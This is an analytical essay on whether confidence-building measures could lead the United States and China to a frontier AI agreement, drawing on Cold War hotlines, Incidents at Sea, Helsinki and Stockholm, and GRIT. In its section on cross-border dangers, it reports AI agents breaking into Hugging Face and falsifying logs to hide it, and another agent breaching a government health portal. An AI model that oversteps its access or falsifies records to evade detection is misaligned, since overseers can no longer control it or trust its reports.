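# Confidence-Building as a Route to an International AI Agreement: Lessons from the Montreal Protocol and Nuclear Nonproliferation

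## What does it mean to reach an AI agreement by building confidence?

A confidence-building measure (CBM) is a step rivals take to inform, contact or reassure each other so that neither misreads the other's intentions. Examples include a hotline between two capitals and advance notice of a military exercise. CBMs do not limit what either side may possess. Some people who work on AI policy want the United States and China to begin with CBMs and move over several years to a binding agreement on the most advanced AI, with an international institution to uphold it. As precedents, they cite the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, and the nuclear nonproliferation regime, the set of treaties, organizations, rules and habits that grew up around the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968.

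### Frontier AI and who leads it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. General-purpose models can do a wide range of tasks, from writing text to finding security flaws in software. Training and running these models takes compute, or processing power, which developers measure in chips or in arithmetic operations (FLOP). Compute is the part of AI that governments can control most easily, because customs officers can stop a shipment of chips but can't stop ideas about how to train a model from spreading.

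American firms lead in AI. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) names OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta as the firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that could do any intellectual task a person can. Chinese firms such as DeepSeek have fewer chips and far less money. In the same article, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment put the value of OpenAI near $800 billion and the value of China's leading listed AI companies at $20 billion. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that President Trump claimed in September 2026 that the United States was ahead "by at least a year, maybe a year and a half". Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks China is still close enough to believe it can catch up, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident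 channel*.

### Dangers that cross borders

Why would the two talk at all? Several of the dangers would not stay in the country that produced them.

Criminals and terrorists can misuse AI from any country. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) reviewed the evidence on general-purpose AI with over 100 experts. According to the AAP press release *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, criminals already use these systems in cyberattacks, and underground markets sell ready-made tools that lower the skill an attacker needs. Many people also worry that AI could help with biological or chemical weapons. Neither the United States nor China gains if a terrorist group succeeds, so misuse is probably the easiest subject for them to discuss.

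Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot stop it. The extreme form is still a forecast, but milder cases have happened. VOA recounts that nearly 700 autonomous agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) running on OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide the break-in by falsifying logs. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. If an American AI agent got into a Chinese ministry's network, it would look just like an American attack for the first few hours.

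Military accidents are an older worry. The Irregular Warfare Center recounts how Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, judged a satellite warning of an American missile to be false in 1983. Sunlight on clouds had triggered the warning. Faster military AI leaves an officer like Petrov less time to question such a warning. SIPRI's *Advancing governance at the nexus* (2025) found no dedicated governance framework for AI in nuclear systems.

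The AI race also gives a firm or state that fears coming second a reason to spend less time on testing. In the simulation games described in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), competition led firms to ignore or minimise their safety work. Role-play is weak evidence of how governments would behave, but the incentive to cut testing is clear without it.

### The security dilemma

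Shared danger does not by itself produce cooperation. The standard explanation is the security dilemma, in which one state's steps to protect itself make another feel less safe and respond in kind. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, contrasted this with life inside a country, where a householder can put bars on the windows without alarming the neighbors. Britain before the First World War needed a navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but that navy also threatened every state with a coast, including Germany.

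Washington restricts China's access to advanced chips to protect its lead, but Beijing sees an attempt to hold China down. When the two governments held official AI talks in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese delegation set aside American worries about runaway AI and turned to export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, told the newspaper that Chinese officials naturally view any American proposal for limits as "a trap". Chinese officials say that their country cares more about applications than AGI, but Sheehan described Americans who wonder whether this is cover for a secret programme "hidden in the mountains somewhere". The pattern continued into November 2026, when the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips on the 16th and two Chinese ministries objected. On the 19th, Xi Jinping asked Trump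 for closer coordination on AI's safety risks, according to the state-run Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

Jervis argued that the severity of the security dilemma depends mostly on what happens to a state that holds back while its rival does not. A state can wait and see if it could survive a rival's cheating, but it will arm at the first ambiguous sign if it expects the cheating to be fatal. This is a problem for an AI agreement because many people in Washington describe the AI contest as winner-takes-all. Jervis also pointed out that leaders cannot bind their successors, so even a rival with honest intentions today may have different ones in five years. A hotline does not remove that risk.

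### Two games that look alike

Whether reassurance can help depends on what each state would do if it were sure the other would hold back. The tables below show two cases from game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choice. In both, each of two states chooses either to hold back or to race. The numbers rank the outcomes for each state from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with State A's number first.

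**Prisoner's dilemma**

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

**Assurance problem**

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, A and B each do better by racing, whatever the other does, so they end at 2, 2 although both would prefer 3, 3. In the assurance problem, also called a stag hunt or a trust dilemma, A's favourite outcome is mutual restraint, and A races only out of fear that B will.

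CBMs can persuade A to hold back in the assurance problem but not in the prisoner's dilemma, because they work by raising *p*, the probability A assigns to B holding back. If the ranks are treated as points, holding back in the prisoner's dilemma scores A an average of 1 + 2*p* and racing scores 2 + 2*p*. Racing scores one point more whatever *p* is, so A would cheat even if it trusted B completely. In the assurance problem, holding back scores 1 + 3*p* and racing scores 2 + *p*, so A holds back once *p* passes one half.

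However, Jervis observed that the prisoner's dilemma comes to resemble the stag hunt when the same players meet repeatedly with no end in sight, because a player who cheats now loses the others' cooperation later. This applies to trade disputes, which recur, but not to a race that ends when one side wins.

### Which game is the AI race?

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) makes the pessimistic case with a model in which a state's security is its own AI capability minus a weighted share of its rival's. A state that pauses for safety immediately loses ground if its rival continues, while the harm from a badly controlled system would come later. Both states therefore cut safety to the minimum.

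*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the case for racing undermines itself. That case assumes that the first state to build superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability at nearly everything) gains a decisive military advantage. If so, a rival has reason to strike the data centres before the project finishes. A system able to defeat any army also threatens its own makers if they lose control of it, and rushing leaves them less time to learn how to control it. Even if neither happens, the few people in charge of the system hold more power than any constitution can check. Winning the race is therefore worse than mutual restraint, which makes the game an assurance problem. The paper's illustrative payoffs are 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for a mutual race and 0 for holding back alone. On those numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks the chance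 that its rival will do the same is above one in nine.

That bar is very low, and it comes from illustrative numbers. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), whether states race or cooperate depends on their beliefs. States tend to accelerate when the advantage of being first exceeds the perceived risk of rushing. If the perceived risk is larger, cooperation becomes more stable, though states may still race.

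In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) calculate how harmful a catastrophe must be before a state prefers pausing to racing. (Their paper is a preprint, and some of them work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence.) They measure the harm on a scale where a safe victory is worth 1, and assume that a state that wins by racing runs a 15% risk of catastrophe. They first consider two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all contest, with little doubt about the technology. If the harm is below about 1.6, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. If it is above about 8.9, pausing is. Trust decides the outcome only between these thresholds, where the states face the assurance problem. If the loser of the race keeps 30% of the winner's payoff instead of nothing, the lower threshold falls to about 0.8.

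In the model, a capability gap makes the leader more willing to pause and the follower less willing, since the follower's best chance is to cut corners while the leader is careful. The opposite has so far been true of the leader in American politics, where Trump gave the US lead as his reason for "not going to be putting on brakes". The model leaves out what the leader loses by delaying, which may partly explain this.

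These are toy models, and nobody knows the true payoffs, but they show that talks between governments can have two separate effects. Reassurance makes each side think the other is more likely to hold back. Shared evidence about the dangers changes how bad a catastrophe looks, and so can change which game the two are playing. The Chinese delegates in Switzerland who found loss of control too theoretical needed shared evidence more than reassurance. The game may also differ by subject. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a test of how AI models behave in strategic situations, treats capability races as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. If that is right, CBMs are more likely to work for testing standards than for limits on capability.

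### Five kinds of agreement

People use several terms loosely in this debate, and the differences matter.

Governments use confidence-building measures (CBMs) to share information and stay in contact. For example, the United States and China agreed to set up an incident channel in September 2026, which each government will use to warn the other of a serious event involving AI. Neither has to give up chips or models to do this. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the wider dialogue as a way to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", in Reuters' *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026).

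Arms control limits the weapons rivals may have or what they may do with them. The New START treaty of 2010, for example, capped the deployed strategic nuclear warheads of the United States and Russia at 1,550 each. Nonproliferation agreements, such as the Non-Proliferation Treaty, aim to keep a weapon from spreading to those who lack it. The distinction matters for AI because the two leaders might agree to keep dangerous systems from third parties long before they agree to restrain themselves. Root (2026) finds in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* that shared risks such as misuse could create conditions for cooperation on nonproliferation.

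International environmental regulation limits a harmful by-product of ordinary industry, as the Montreal Protocol did with ozone-depleting chemicals. Reconciliation is a lasting change in which two rival states stop treating each other as likely enemies. France and Germany reconciled after 1945. An arms control treaty does not require reconciliation, and the United States and the Soviet Union signed several without it.

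### The route as four claims

The proposal to reach an AI agreement by building confidence rests on four claims:

1. CBMs reduce mistrust between the rivals.
2. Reduced mistrust makes limits on AI negotiable.
3. The parties can check whether the others observe those limits. (The means of checking go by the name of verification.)
4. An institution then keeps the limits in force, through changes of government and technology.

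Each claim can be true even if the next one is false. Two governments may answer each other's calls for decades without limiting anything. Or they may agree on a limit that no inspector can check, which leaves both exposed to breakout, where a party that appears to be complying acquires the forbidden capability before others can respond.

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* supports the order of the steps: the best chances of a good outcome in its games came from early recognition of the problem, then years of trust-building, then treaties with strong verification. Doubters dispute different steps. Senator Richard Blumenthal, whom Semafor quoted in May 2026, questioned the first claim. He was not sure that China is "a trustworthy partner" and expected a channel to lead to theft of intellectual property. McGuire accepts that dialogue can build confidence but doubts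 the second claim. In VOA's account, he thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most that the relationship can bear. Some supporters of talks never wanted to go through all the steps. A September 2026 column in the Jewish World Review asked only that each side see enough of what the other fears.

The fourth claim covers very different bodies. The Institute for Law & AI's *International AI Institutions* sorts the proposals into seven models, ranging from scientific panels to agencies that enforce restrictions.

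### Why these two precedents?

The nuclear comparison appeals to people because it involves rivals, a catastrophic technology with civilian uses, and a working inspectorate, the International Atomic Energy Agency. An article on the international-law site Völkerrechtsblog argued that AI needs its own institution for the same reason nuclear technology did, and noted that China formally proposed one in July 2025. The Finnish institute FIIA defended the analogy in a briefing but acknowledged that others think it distracts from what is new about AI. The Montreal Protocol appeals because every state joined and because the binding cuts followed a framework convention, a treaty that sets up cooperation first and leaves the limits to later protocols. This sequence looks much like the route proposed for AI.

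The Montreal Protocol and the nuclear nonproliferation regime solved different problems. A nuclear weapon gives its owner power over others, so the nonproliferation regime has to stop states from acquiring something they might badly want and could hide. Ozone-depleting chemicals gave nobody a military edge, and they harmed the countries that made them along with everyone else. Countries instead had to settle who would pay for substitutes, and some might have left the cost to others.

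AI resembles both ozone depletion and nuclear weapons in some ways. An AI system out of control would harm its builder and the builder's rival, much as a thinner ozone layer would, while a system under control could be a weapon. A treaty to keep dangerous models from terrorists would require the United States and China to police others, whereas one to slow the development of frontier AI would require them to restrain their own firms. The governments of the big chemical producers did the same to protect the ozone layer, but the United States and China each regard AI as a source of military power.

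## How do confidence-building measures work between adversaries?

The case for using confidence-building measures to reach an AI agreement starts from the claim that they reduce mistrust. Most of the evidence for this claim comes from the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union both feared an unintended nuclear war. Diplomats adopted the term in the 1970s, but the practice is older. European armies were inviting foreign officers to watch their exercises before the First World War, according to *East–West Confidence-Building* (Darilek, 1998).

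### Four kinds of measure

Communication measures, such as hotlines, give a government a quick way to ask its rival what is going on. They help when the rival answers and a brief explanation could clear up a misunderstanding.

Information measures commit states to share facts on a schedule, such as where their forces are or when they plan to hold exercises. An exercise announced a year ahead is less frightening than one spotted by satellite on the day. Intelligence services would find out much of this anyway. Darilek thinks that sharing it by agreement may matter more than the details, because armies get used to giving each other information.

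Observation measures let one side see what the other is doing, through invited observers or inspectors. Constraint measures restrict what forces may do, for example by banning mock attacks or capping the size of exercises, but do not limit the number of ships and tanks. Puscas notes in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, that constraint measures are the rarest kind in multilateral talks.

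A confidence-building measure reassures a rival to the extent that a state with hostile aims would be unwilling to copy it. Political scientists call such a measure a costly signal. Suppose, for illustration, that State A sees State B massing troops for an exercise and puts the chance that it covers an attack at 10%. Advance notice from B should barely change that estimate, since an attacker could send the same notice. Now suppose B admits inspectors. If a peaceful state would always do so and an attacker would do so only one time in five, the chance of an attack falls to (0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 1), or about 2%.

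### The Moscow–Washington hotline

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev took hours to arrive. The two governments agreed on a direct link the following June. It had two telegraph circuits, one by cable and one by radio, and carried text rather than speech. Text gave translators time to work and reduced the risk of misspeaking.

Puscas notes that US and Soviet leaders used the hotline during the Arab–Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973. In 1967, after Israeli forces attacked the American ship USS Liberty, President Johnson used it to tell Moscow that US carrier aircraft were flying to the ship's aid. Soviet commanders might otherwise have thought that the United States was entering the war. Both sides valued the hotline enough to add a fax line in 1984. In 1987, they agreed to open Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in both capitals to handle the notifications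 that other agreements required.

The hotline did nothing to slow the arms race. The Soviet nuclear arsenal went on growing for more than twenty years after 1963.

### Rules for warships

In the 1960s, American and Soviet ships deliberately bumped each other, and aircraft flew mock attacks on ships. In May 1968, a Soviet bomber made several close passes of the carrier USS Essex, then crashed into the Norwegian Sea, killing everyone on the plane. Washington had proposed talks that spring, and the two navies signed the Incidents at Sea agreement in May 1972.

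*The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* (Pedrozo, 2012) describes the terms of the 1972 U.S.-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement. Ships must stay well clear of each other and keep out of the way of the other side's formations. A ship that shadows another must not endanger it. Captains may not simulate attacks, launch objects towards passing ships or shine lights at the other ship's bridge, and pilots may not perform aerobatics overhead. Each side must give advance warning of dangerous activities on the high seas. A 1973 protocol also banned mock attacks on non-military ships. Delegations from the two navies meet every year to review complaints.

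Incidents fell from 100 a year to 40 within two years, according to Pedrozo, who takes the figures from an article by a retired American admiral. These figures are a rough guide, because the navies themselves decide what counts as an incident. *Trust Began with a Lie*, by the naval historian Winkler (2016), also describes a substantial drop over the first decade. But 1972 was a high point of détente, the relaxation of tension between the two blocs, and some of the fall might have happened without any agreement.

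Periods of worse relations provide better evidence. In 1973, nearly 150 American and Soviet warships crowded into the eastern Mediterranean during the Yom Kippur War without a serious incident between them. In April 1980, four months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the US Navy accused Soviet forces of breaking the rules eight times around the USS Harlan County, a landing ship watching an exercise in the Barents Sea. *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022) recounts that the head of the US Navy considered postponing the annual review. A Pentagon lawyer objected that the review was the place to seek redress and that Moscow might treat a postponement as a breach. The Americans went to Moscow on schedule but turned down the lavish parties, while their hosts kept pointing out that the Soviet navy had not invaded Afghanistan.

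The agreement faced a harder test in September 1983, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner. Soviet ships harassed the American and Japanese vessels searching for the wreckage. The United States protested through the agreement's procedure, and the harassment stopped.

The agreement was narrow, and it was run by professionals who shared an interest in avoiding deaths at sea. Before the first review in 1973, the chief American delegate told his team to take no interest in Soviet secrets. Both sides raised complaints, and the US Navy changed how its pilots intercepted Soviet bombers after the Soviets brought up the matter. The Soviet navy also liked being treated as an equal, a status the Soviet army did not have.

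The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement could not settle disputes over where ships were entitled to sail. In 1988, two American warships asserted a right of passage through waters off Crimea that Moscow claimed, and Soviet ships deliberately bumped them.

### From Helsinki to Stockholm

On land, the main fear was that a military exercise might turn into an invasion. The Helsinki Final Act, signed by 35 states in 1975, contained the first general set of European confidence-building measures. Neutral countries had pushed for them, and neither superpower was keen. The Stockholm Document of 1986 went much further.

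| | Helsinki, 1975 | Stockholm, 1986 |
|---|---|---|
| **Status** | Voluntary | Mandatory |
| **Exercises requiring notice** | Above 25,000 troops | From 13,000 troops or 300 tanks |
| **Length of notice** | 21 days | 42 days |
| **Foreign observers** | If the host chooses | Required above 17,000 troops (5,000 for amphibious or airborne forces) |
| **Inspection** | None | On demand, with no right of refusal, up to three a year in each country |
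| **Very large exercises** | No restriction | One to two years' notice above 40,000 troops |

Critics of the Helsinki rules saw at once that a state could give notice of an exercise to lull its neighbours before an attack, or to threaten them. In 1981 the Soviet Union massed forces near Poland to frighten the reformers there, and the notice requirement did not prevent this. The rules also did not cover activities that involved few soldiers, such as Able Archer, a 1983 NATO exercise that rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons. It alarmed some Soviet officials, though historians disagree about how much.

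The Stockholm inspections put a would-be attacker in what Darilek calls a "double bind". It could obey the rules and risk discovery, or refuse an inspection and lose the advantage of surprise. In August 1987 American officers carried out the first inspection, of a Soviet exercise near Minsk. The rules still had gaps, since a country had to accept only three inspections a year and did not have to give other countries advance notice of alerts called without warning to its own troops.

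The Vienna Documents of 1990 and 1992 lowered the threshold for notice of military exercises to 9,000 troops or 250 tanks. They also imposed caps on exercises, including a limit of one above 40,000 troops every two years.

In November 1990 the members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact signed the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe. This arms control treaty limited each bloc to 20,000 tanks, 20,000 artillery pieces, 30,000 armoured combat vehicles, 6,800 combat aircraft and 2,000 attack helicopters between the Atlantic and the Urals. NATO had also wanted it to restrict large exercises and keep some equipment in monitored storage, but the negotiators dropped those clauses because they were short of time and the Soviet threat was fading. Limits on behaviour are therefore not always the easy first step. Darilek concludes that governments may find it easier to give up weapons than to accept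 strict limits on how they use the rest.

### The Biological Weapons Convention's forms

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological weapons but has no inspectors. In 1986 its members agreed to exchange information every year instead, and they later added more topics. They report on laboratories and biological defence programmes, unusual outbreaks of disease, relevant laws, past weapons programmes and vaccine factories. They dropped a further topic, contacts between scientists, in 2011.

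For most of the next three decades, fewer than half of the members filed a return in any given year. Filling in the forms takes work, nobody penalises a state that skips them, and many of the states that don't file have little to declare, so other members can infer almost nothing from a missing return.

A completed form may not reveal much to other states either. The Soviet Union began filing in 1987 while it ran a vast secret weapons programme in breach of the convention. Boris Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992, after the Soviet collapse. No inspector could check the filings, so a violator could fill in the forms as easily as an honest state, whereas the Stockholm inspections were much harder to fake.

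### Unanswered calls between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have had a hotline between their leaders since 1998. That year they also signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, which set up annual talks on safety at sea. It borrowed many provisions from the 1972 U.S.-Soviet agreement but left out the signalling system that the two navies had used, according to an article from the U.S. Naval Institute.

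On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance plane about seventy miles off Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the American crew made an emergency landing on the island. For hours, Chinese officials did not take calls from the US embassy. China held the crew for eleven days. The special meeting under the maritime agreement took place in September, too late to help resolve the crisis.

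The American and Chinese defence ministries set up their own telephone link in 2008. China called off the maritime talks in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. The US Navy had faced a similar choice in 1980 and went ahead with its meeting in Moscow. On 4 February 2023, just after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, the Pentagon asked for a call between the defence ministers. China refused, saying the United States had not created the right atmosphere. The two sides later agreed to resume high-level military communication (Security and Human Rights Monitor, 2024).

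Part of the explanation may be bureaucratic, since Chinese officers have little freedom to speak to foreigners without approval from above. The other part is harder to fix because, according to a National Defense University study, China harasses American surveillance ships and aircraft to raise the costs and risks of their missions and so change Washington's behaviour. If so, Beijing has no misunderstanding to clear up, and it would expect a dependable hotline to encourage more American patrols by making them safer.

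Pedrozo opposed an Incidents at Sea agreement with China partly because Moscow had shared Washington's interest in free navigation, whereas Beijing disputes the right of foreign militaries to operate within 200 nautical miles of its coast. Much of the harassment of U.S. ships also came from civilian vessels, which a deal between navies would not cover. In 2009, for example, two cargo ships directed by Chinese government vessels forced the USNS Impeccable to make an emergency stop. His further argument, that such a deal would flatter a weak Chinese navy, is less convincing today. In 2014 the two governments agreed on non-binding rules for encounters at sea, but they still disagree about U.S. patrols in those waters.

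### Behavioral arms control

Kühn and Williams (2024) propose a way to work around China's reluctance in *Behavioral Arms Control and East Asia*. They argue that classical arms control is dead because the treaties between Washington and Moscow have mostly lapsed or stopped working, China never joined them, and partisan deadlock makes it hard for an American president to conclude new ones and keep them. They suggest informal initiatives aimed at the actions most likely to cause escalation, whatever weapons each side owns. Governments would make joint or parallel declarations instead of signing treaties. The declarations would cover several fields, including AI and space, and invite other countries to take part.

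For the United States and China, the list includes:

- notice of missile launches, which China already exchanges with Russia;
- restraint in cyberattacks on nuclear command systems and in attacks on early-warning satellites;
- human oversight of any AI used in decisions about nuclear weapons;
- a pledge to stop testing weapons that reach their targets through low Earth orbit;
- talks on nuclear doctrine, and an American statement that each country is vulnerable to the other's nuclear weapons.

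Kühn and Williams think this approach could appeal to Beijing because it doesn't begin with verified limits on nuclear forces, which China rejects, and because it offers China recognition as a responsible great power. They hope it will serve as an interim measure until formal limits become possible. Their model is the parallel cuts in short-range nuclear weapons that Washington and Moscow announced in the early 1990s without a treaty.

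They also raise the serious objection that it is unclear who decides what counts as responsible. Most of the recent codes of conduct come from the United States and its allies, and Beijing may see them as American rules. Of the measures on the list, launch notices look like a better place to start than promises not to prepare cyberattacks on command systems. Each side would soon learn whether the other gives notice as promised, because launches are visible, whereas a dishonest state could prepare a cyberattack in secret after promising not to.

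### Cause or consequence?

Supporters of confidence-building measures believe that officers who share their exercise schedules and watch each other's exercises come to doubt that the other side is planning a war, and that politicians can then agree on more. Sceptics think that leaders first decide to improve relations for other reasons, and that the measures are one result of that decision.

In *Rethinking Confidence-Building Measures* (1996), Marie-France Desjardins argued that supporters of CBMs had oversold them, since they need the same painstaking negotiation as other security agreements, can fail just as easily and achieve less. According to Fisher's *The Preconditions of Confidence-Building* (1998), she also feared that states would pursue confidence-building at the expense of their security.

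The timing mostly supports the sceptics. Fisher points to a political change before each step: the Cuban crisis before the hotline, West Germany's treaties with the Soviet Union and Poland before Helsinki, and Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms before Vienna. The Stockholm talks opened in January 1984, when relations were still dreadful, and for a time they were the only East–West arms talks still running. But the Soviet Union accepted inspections on its own soil only in August 1986, more than a year after Gorbachev took power. Darilek finds "no clear, direct connection" between the CBMs and the 1990 treaty, and gives much more weight to the revolutions in Eastern Europe and the Soviet Union, yet he finds it hard to imagine the cuts in forces coming before the CBMs. The CBMs may have been necessary groundwork for the treaty without causing it.

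New CBMs tend to arrive as relations warm, so timing alone can't show which of the two reduces the danger. Comparing two parts of the same relationship would be better evidence. The American and Soviet navies had rules of conduct from 1972, but their armies had no similar agreement until 1989. If encounters at sea stayed calm in the early 1980s while those on land grew more dangerous, the rules deserve the credit, since the political climate was the same for both. Nobody seems to have counted the encounters to find out. The Soviet navy did back down in 1983, which suggests that the rules may have worked at sea. An Air University review of Winkler's book even says that the navies cooperated partly because of the tension between their countries.

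That would show that CBMs change conduct. To test whether they also change beliefs, a historian would look at secret intelligence estimates from both capitals. Supporters would expect analysts to have become less worried about an attack after an inspection or a run of accurate notices, even with the same leaders in power. Sceptics would expect the estimates to have changed mainly when the leaders or their policies did.

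Hughes (2024), in *Is Security Still the Chiefest Enemy?*, found little sign that the European measures made either side believe in the other's good intentions. He gives three reasons. First, states bargained hard over the terms and withheld what they could. For example, there were complaints in 1989 that Soviet units were using special names during exercises, making them harder for observers to identify. Second, the shift from "confidence" to "security" in the 1980s led governments to study what the other side could do rather than what it wanted. Third, the rules did not keep up with changes in military technology.

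The evidence that confidence-building measures restrain behaviour is much stronger than the evidence that they create trust. An AI incident channel might well stop a crisis without making the United States and China more willing to accept limits. That has been the result between India and Pakistan for decades. They have exchanged lists of their nuclear sites every January since 1992, under an agreement not to attack those sites, and continued despite the Kargil war of 1999 and the fighting of May 2025.

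## How have rival states moved from hostility to cooperation?

Two governments must agree before they can set up a hotline or an inspection scheme. In 1962 the American psychologist Charles Osgood published a plan for a government that has no such agreement with its rival. He called it graduated reciprocation in tension reduction (GRIT) and described it as "an arms race in reverse". One state announces a small concession and makes it without waiting for a deal. If the rival responds with its own concession, the first state takes a bigger step.

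### Osgood's rules

Clinton St. Quarterly (1987) quotes six rules from Osgood's book, *An Alternative to War or Surrender*. In plainer words, they are:

1. Start with small risks, and take larger ones only as the rival reciprocates.
2. Vary the steps in kind and place. They can be scientific, cultural, economic or legal as well as military.
3. Don't let the rival predict what the next step will be, or where and when it will come.
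4. Mean it. Allies and enemies will both notice an insincere gesture.
5. Announce each step in public beforehand, explain that it belongs to a policy of reducing tension, and invite the rival to respond in some form.
6. Continue for a considerable time, even if the rival does nothing or a crisis breaks out elsewhere.

Under rules 1 and 6, the initiating state keeps making small concessions until its rival responds. It can do this safely only if no single concession could ruin it, so Osgood wanted it to keep its nuclear deterrent throughout. The nonproliferation researcher Sarah Bidgood notes that his longer 1980 list put much more weight on protecting the initiating state from a rival that cheats.

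*Arms Control without Treaties?* (Bunn and Holloway, 1998) compares GRIT with two other strategies. In tit-for-tat, a state makes one cooperative move and then copies whatever its rival does. In conditional reciprocity, a state says in advance what it wants in return, for example by offering to take 100 warheads off its missiles if its rival does the same. This is close to ordinary bargaining, but without a signed agreement.

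### Kennedy's summer of 1963

After the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy and Khrushchev tried to revive talks on banning all nuclear tests, but could not agree on inspections. On 10 June 1963, in a speech at American University in Washington, Kennedy announced new talks in Moscow and said the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries refrained. The speech drew little response in the United States but was warmly received in the Soviet Union, according to American University's *60th Anniversary of Kennedy Commencement Speech*.

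Five days later, Khrushchev ordered a halt to the production of strategic bombers. Moscow dropped its objection to sending UN observers to Yemen, and Washington stopped opposing full status for Hungary's delegation at the UN. The two governments agreed on the hotline within ten days of the speech. Negotiators finished the Partial Test Ban Treaty in late July, and the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed it on 5 August. It banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It left out underground tests, so the parties could monitor compliance without on-site inspections, as The Daily Item's *JFK's arms control treaty still major milestone* (2013) points out.

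The sociologist Amitai Etzioni treated these months as a trial of Osgood's theory in his 1967 article "The Kennedy Experiment". Much of what happened fits the theory. The steps were public and varied, and most were psychological gestures that gave away little of military value. But the nuclear test halt at the centre of the speech depended on Soviet restraint, which makes it closer to conditional reciprocity.

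Kennedy may not have been following Osgood. The Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (2013) describes Kennedy as familiar with the book. But McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, later said that he had not heard of GRIT at the time and that Kennedy had planned nothing beyond the speech. Kennedy's papers do list a copy of the book, sent by a man in Ann Arbor.

By autumn the thaw was slowing. Etzioni attributed this to the administration's worry about hopes running too high, West Germany's increasingly bitter objections, and the approaching election. The Soviets had also begun to offer initiatives of their own, which Washington had to match or be seen as spoiling the mood. Private talks continued under President Johnson. Both sides trimmed their military budgets and their plans for producing nuclear material. The Soviets withdrew about 20,000 troops from East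 Germany, and the Americans withdrew about 14,000 from West Germany. These exchanges ended after Khrushchev's fall in October 1964 and the escalation in Vietnam.

Sceptics doubt that the test ban treaty achieved much. An essay in The New York Review of Books (1970) called disarmament negotiations "a theater of delusion" and the test ban their outstanding example. After the treaty, the United States tested only underground, but it carried out roughly twice as many nuclear tests as before. The treaty did greatly reduce radioactive fallout. It is hard to tell whether the episode supports GRIT, because the Cuban missile crisis had just badly frightened both leaders, and they might have sought a deal even without conciliatory gestures.

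### Khrushchev's troops and Gorbachev's tanks

Two Soviet leaders made deep unilateral cuts in their armed forces, with very different results.

Between 1953 and 1961, Khrushchev cut the Soviet armed forces by more than two million men. The Eisenhower administration dismissed the cuts as propaganda, arguing that economic conditions had forced Moscow to make them and that troop numbers mattered little in an age of nuclear weapons. Meanwhile, Khrushchev was boasting about his missiles and telling the West that communism would bury it. The United States did not respond cooperatively, and Khrushchev abandoned his latest round of cuts during the Berlin crisis of 1961.

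On 7 December 1988, Mikhail Gorbachev told the UN General Assembly that the Soviet Union would cut 500,000 troops within two years, whatever happened in the coming talks on conventional forces. He also promised to disband six tank divisions stationed in East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary, and to withdraw 50,000 men and 5,000 tanks from those countries. The withdrawals went further than anything NATO had asked for in 14 years of talks. The chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff said that completing them would in practice remove the threat of a surprise conventional attack on Western Europe.

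NATO responded slowly. In May 1989 it offered to negotiate limits on combat aircraft and attack helicopters, which it had previously refused to discuss, and it later gave up a new short-range nuclear missile planned for Germany. Soviet generals complained that this was too little and that the West would not consider cuts in naval forces, where it was furthest ahead. Many who shared their anger supported the failed coup against Gorbachev in August 1991.

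The following month, President George H. W. Bush announced that he would bring home most American short-range nuclear weapons and dismantle more than 3,000 warheads. Eight days later Gorbachev promised to withdraw a larger number, expected to exceed 10,000. Both leaders acted without a treaty or verification. Bush worried mainly that Moscow might lose control of weapons scattered around a collapsing country, so both governments had an interest in moving them quickly.

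Bunn and Holloway judge that Gorbachev's cuts had more important long-term results than any other unilateral initiative they studied.

### The arithmetic of trust

In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, the political scientist Andrew Kydd (2000) offers a way to explain why Gorbachev's cuts reassured the West when Khrushchev's had not. He shows that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation.

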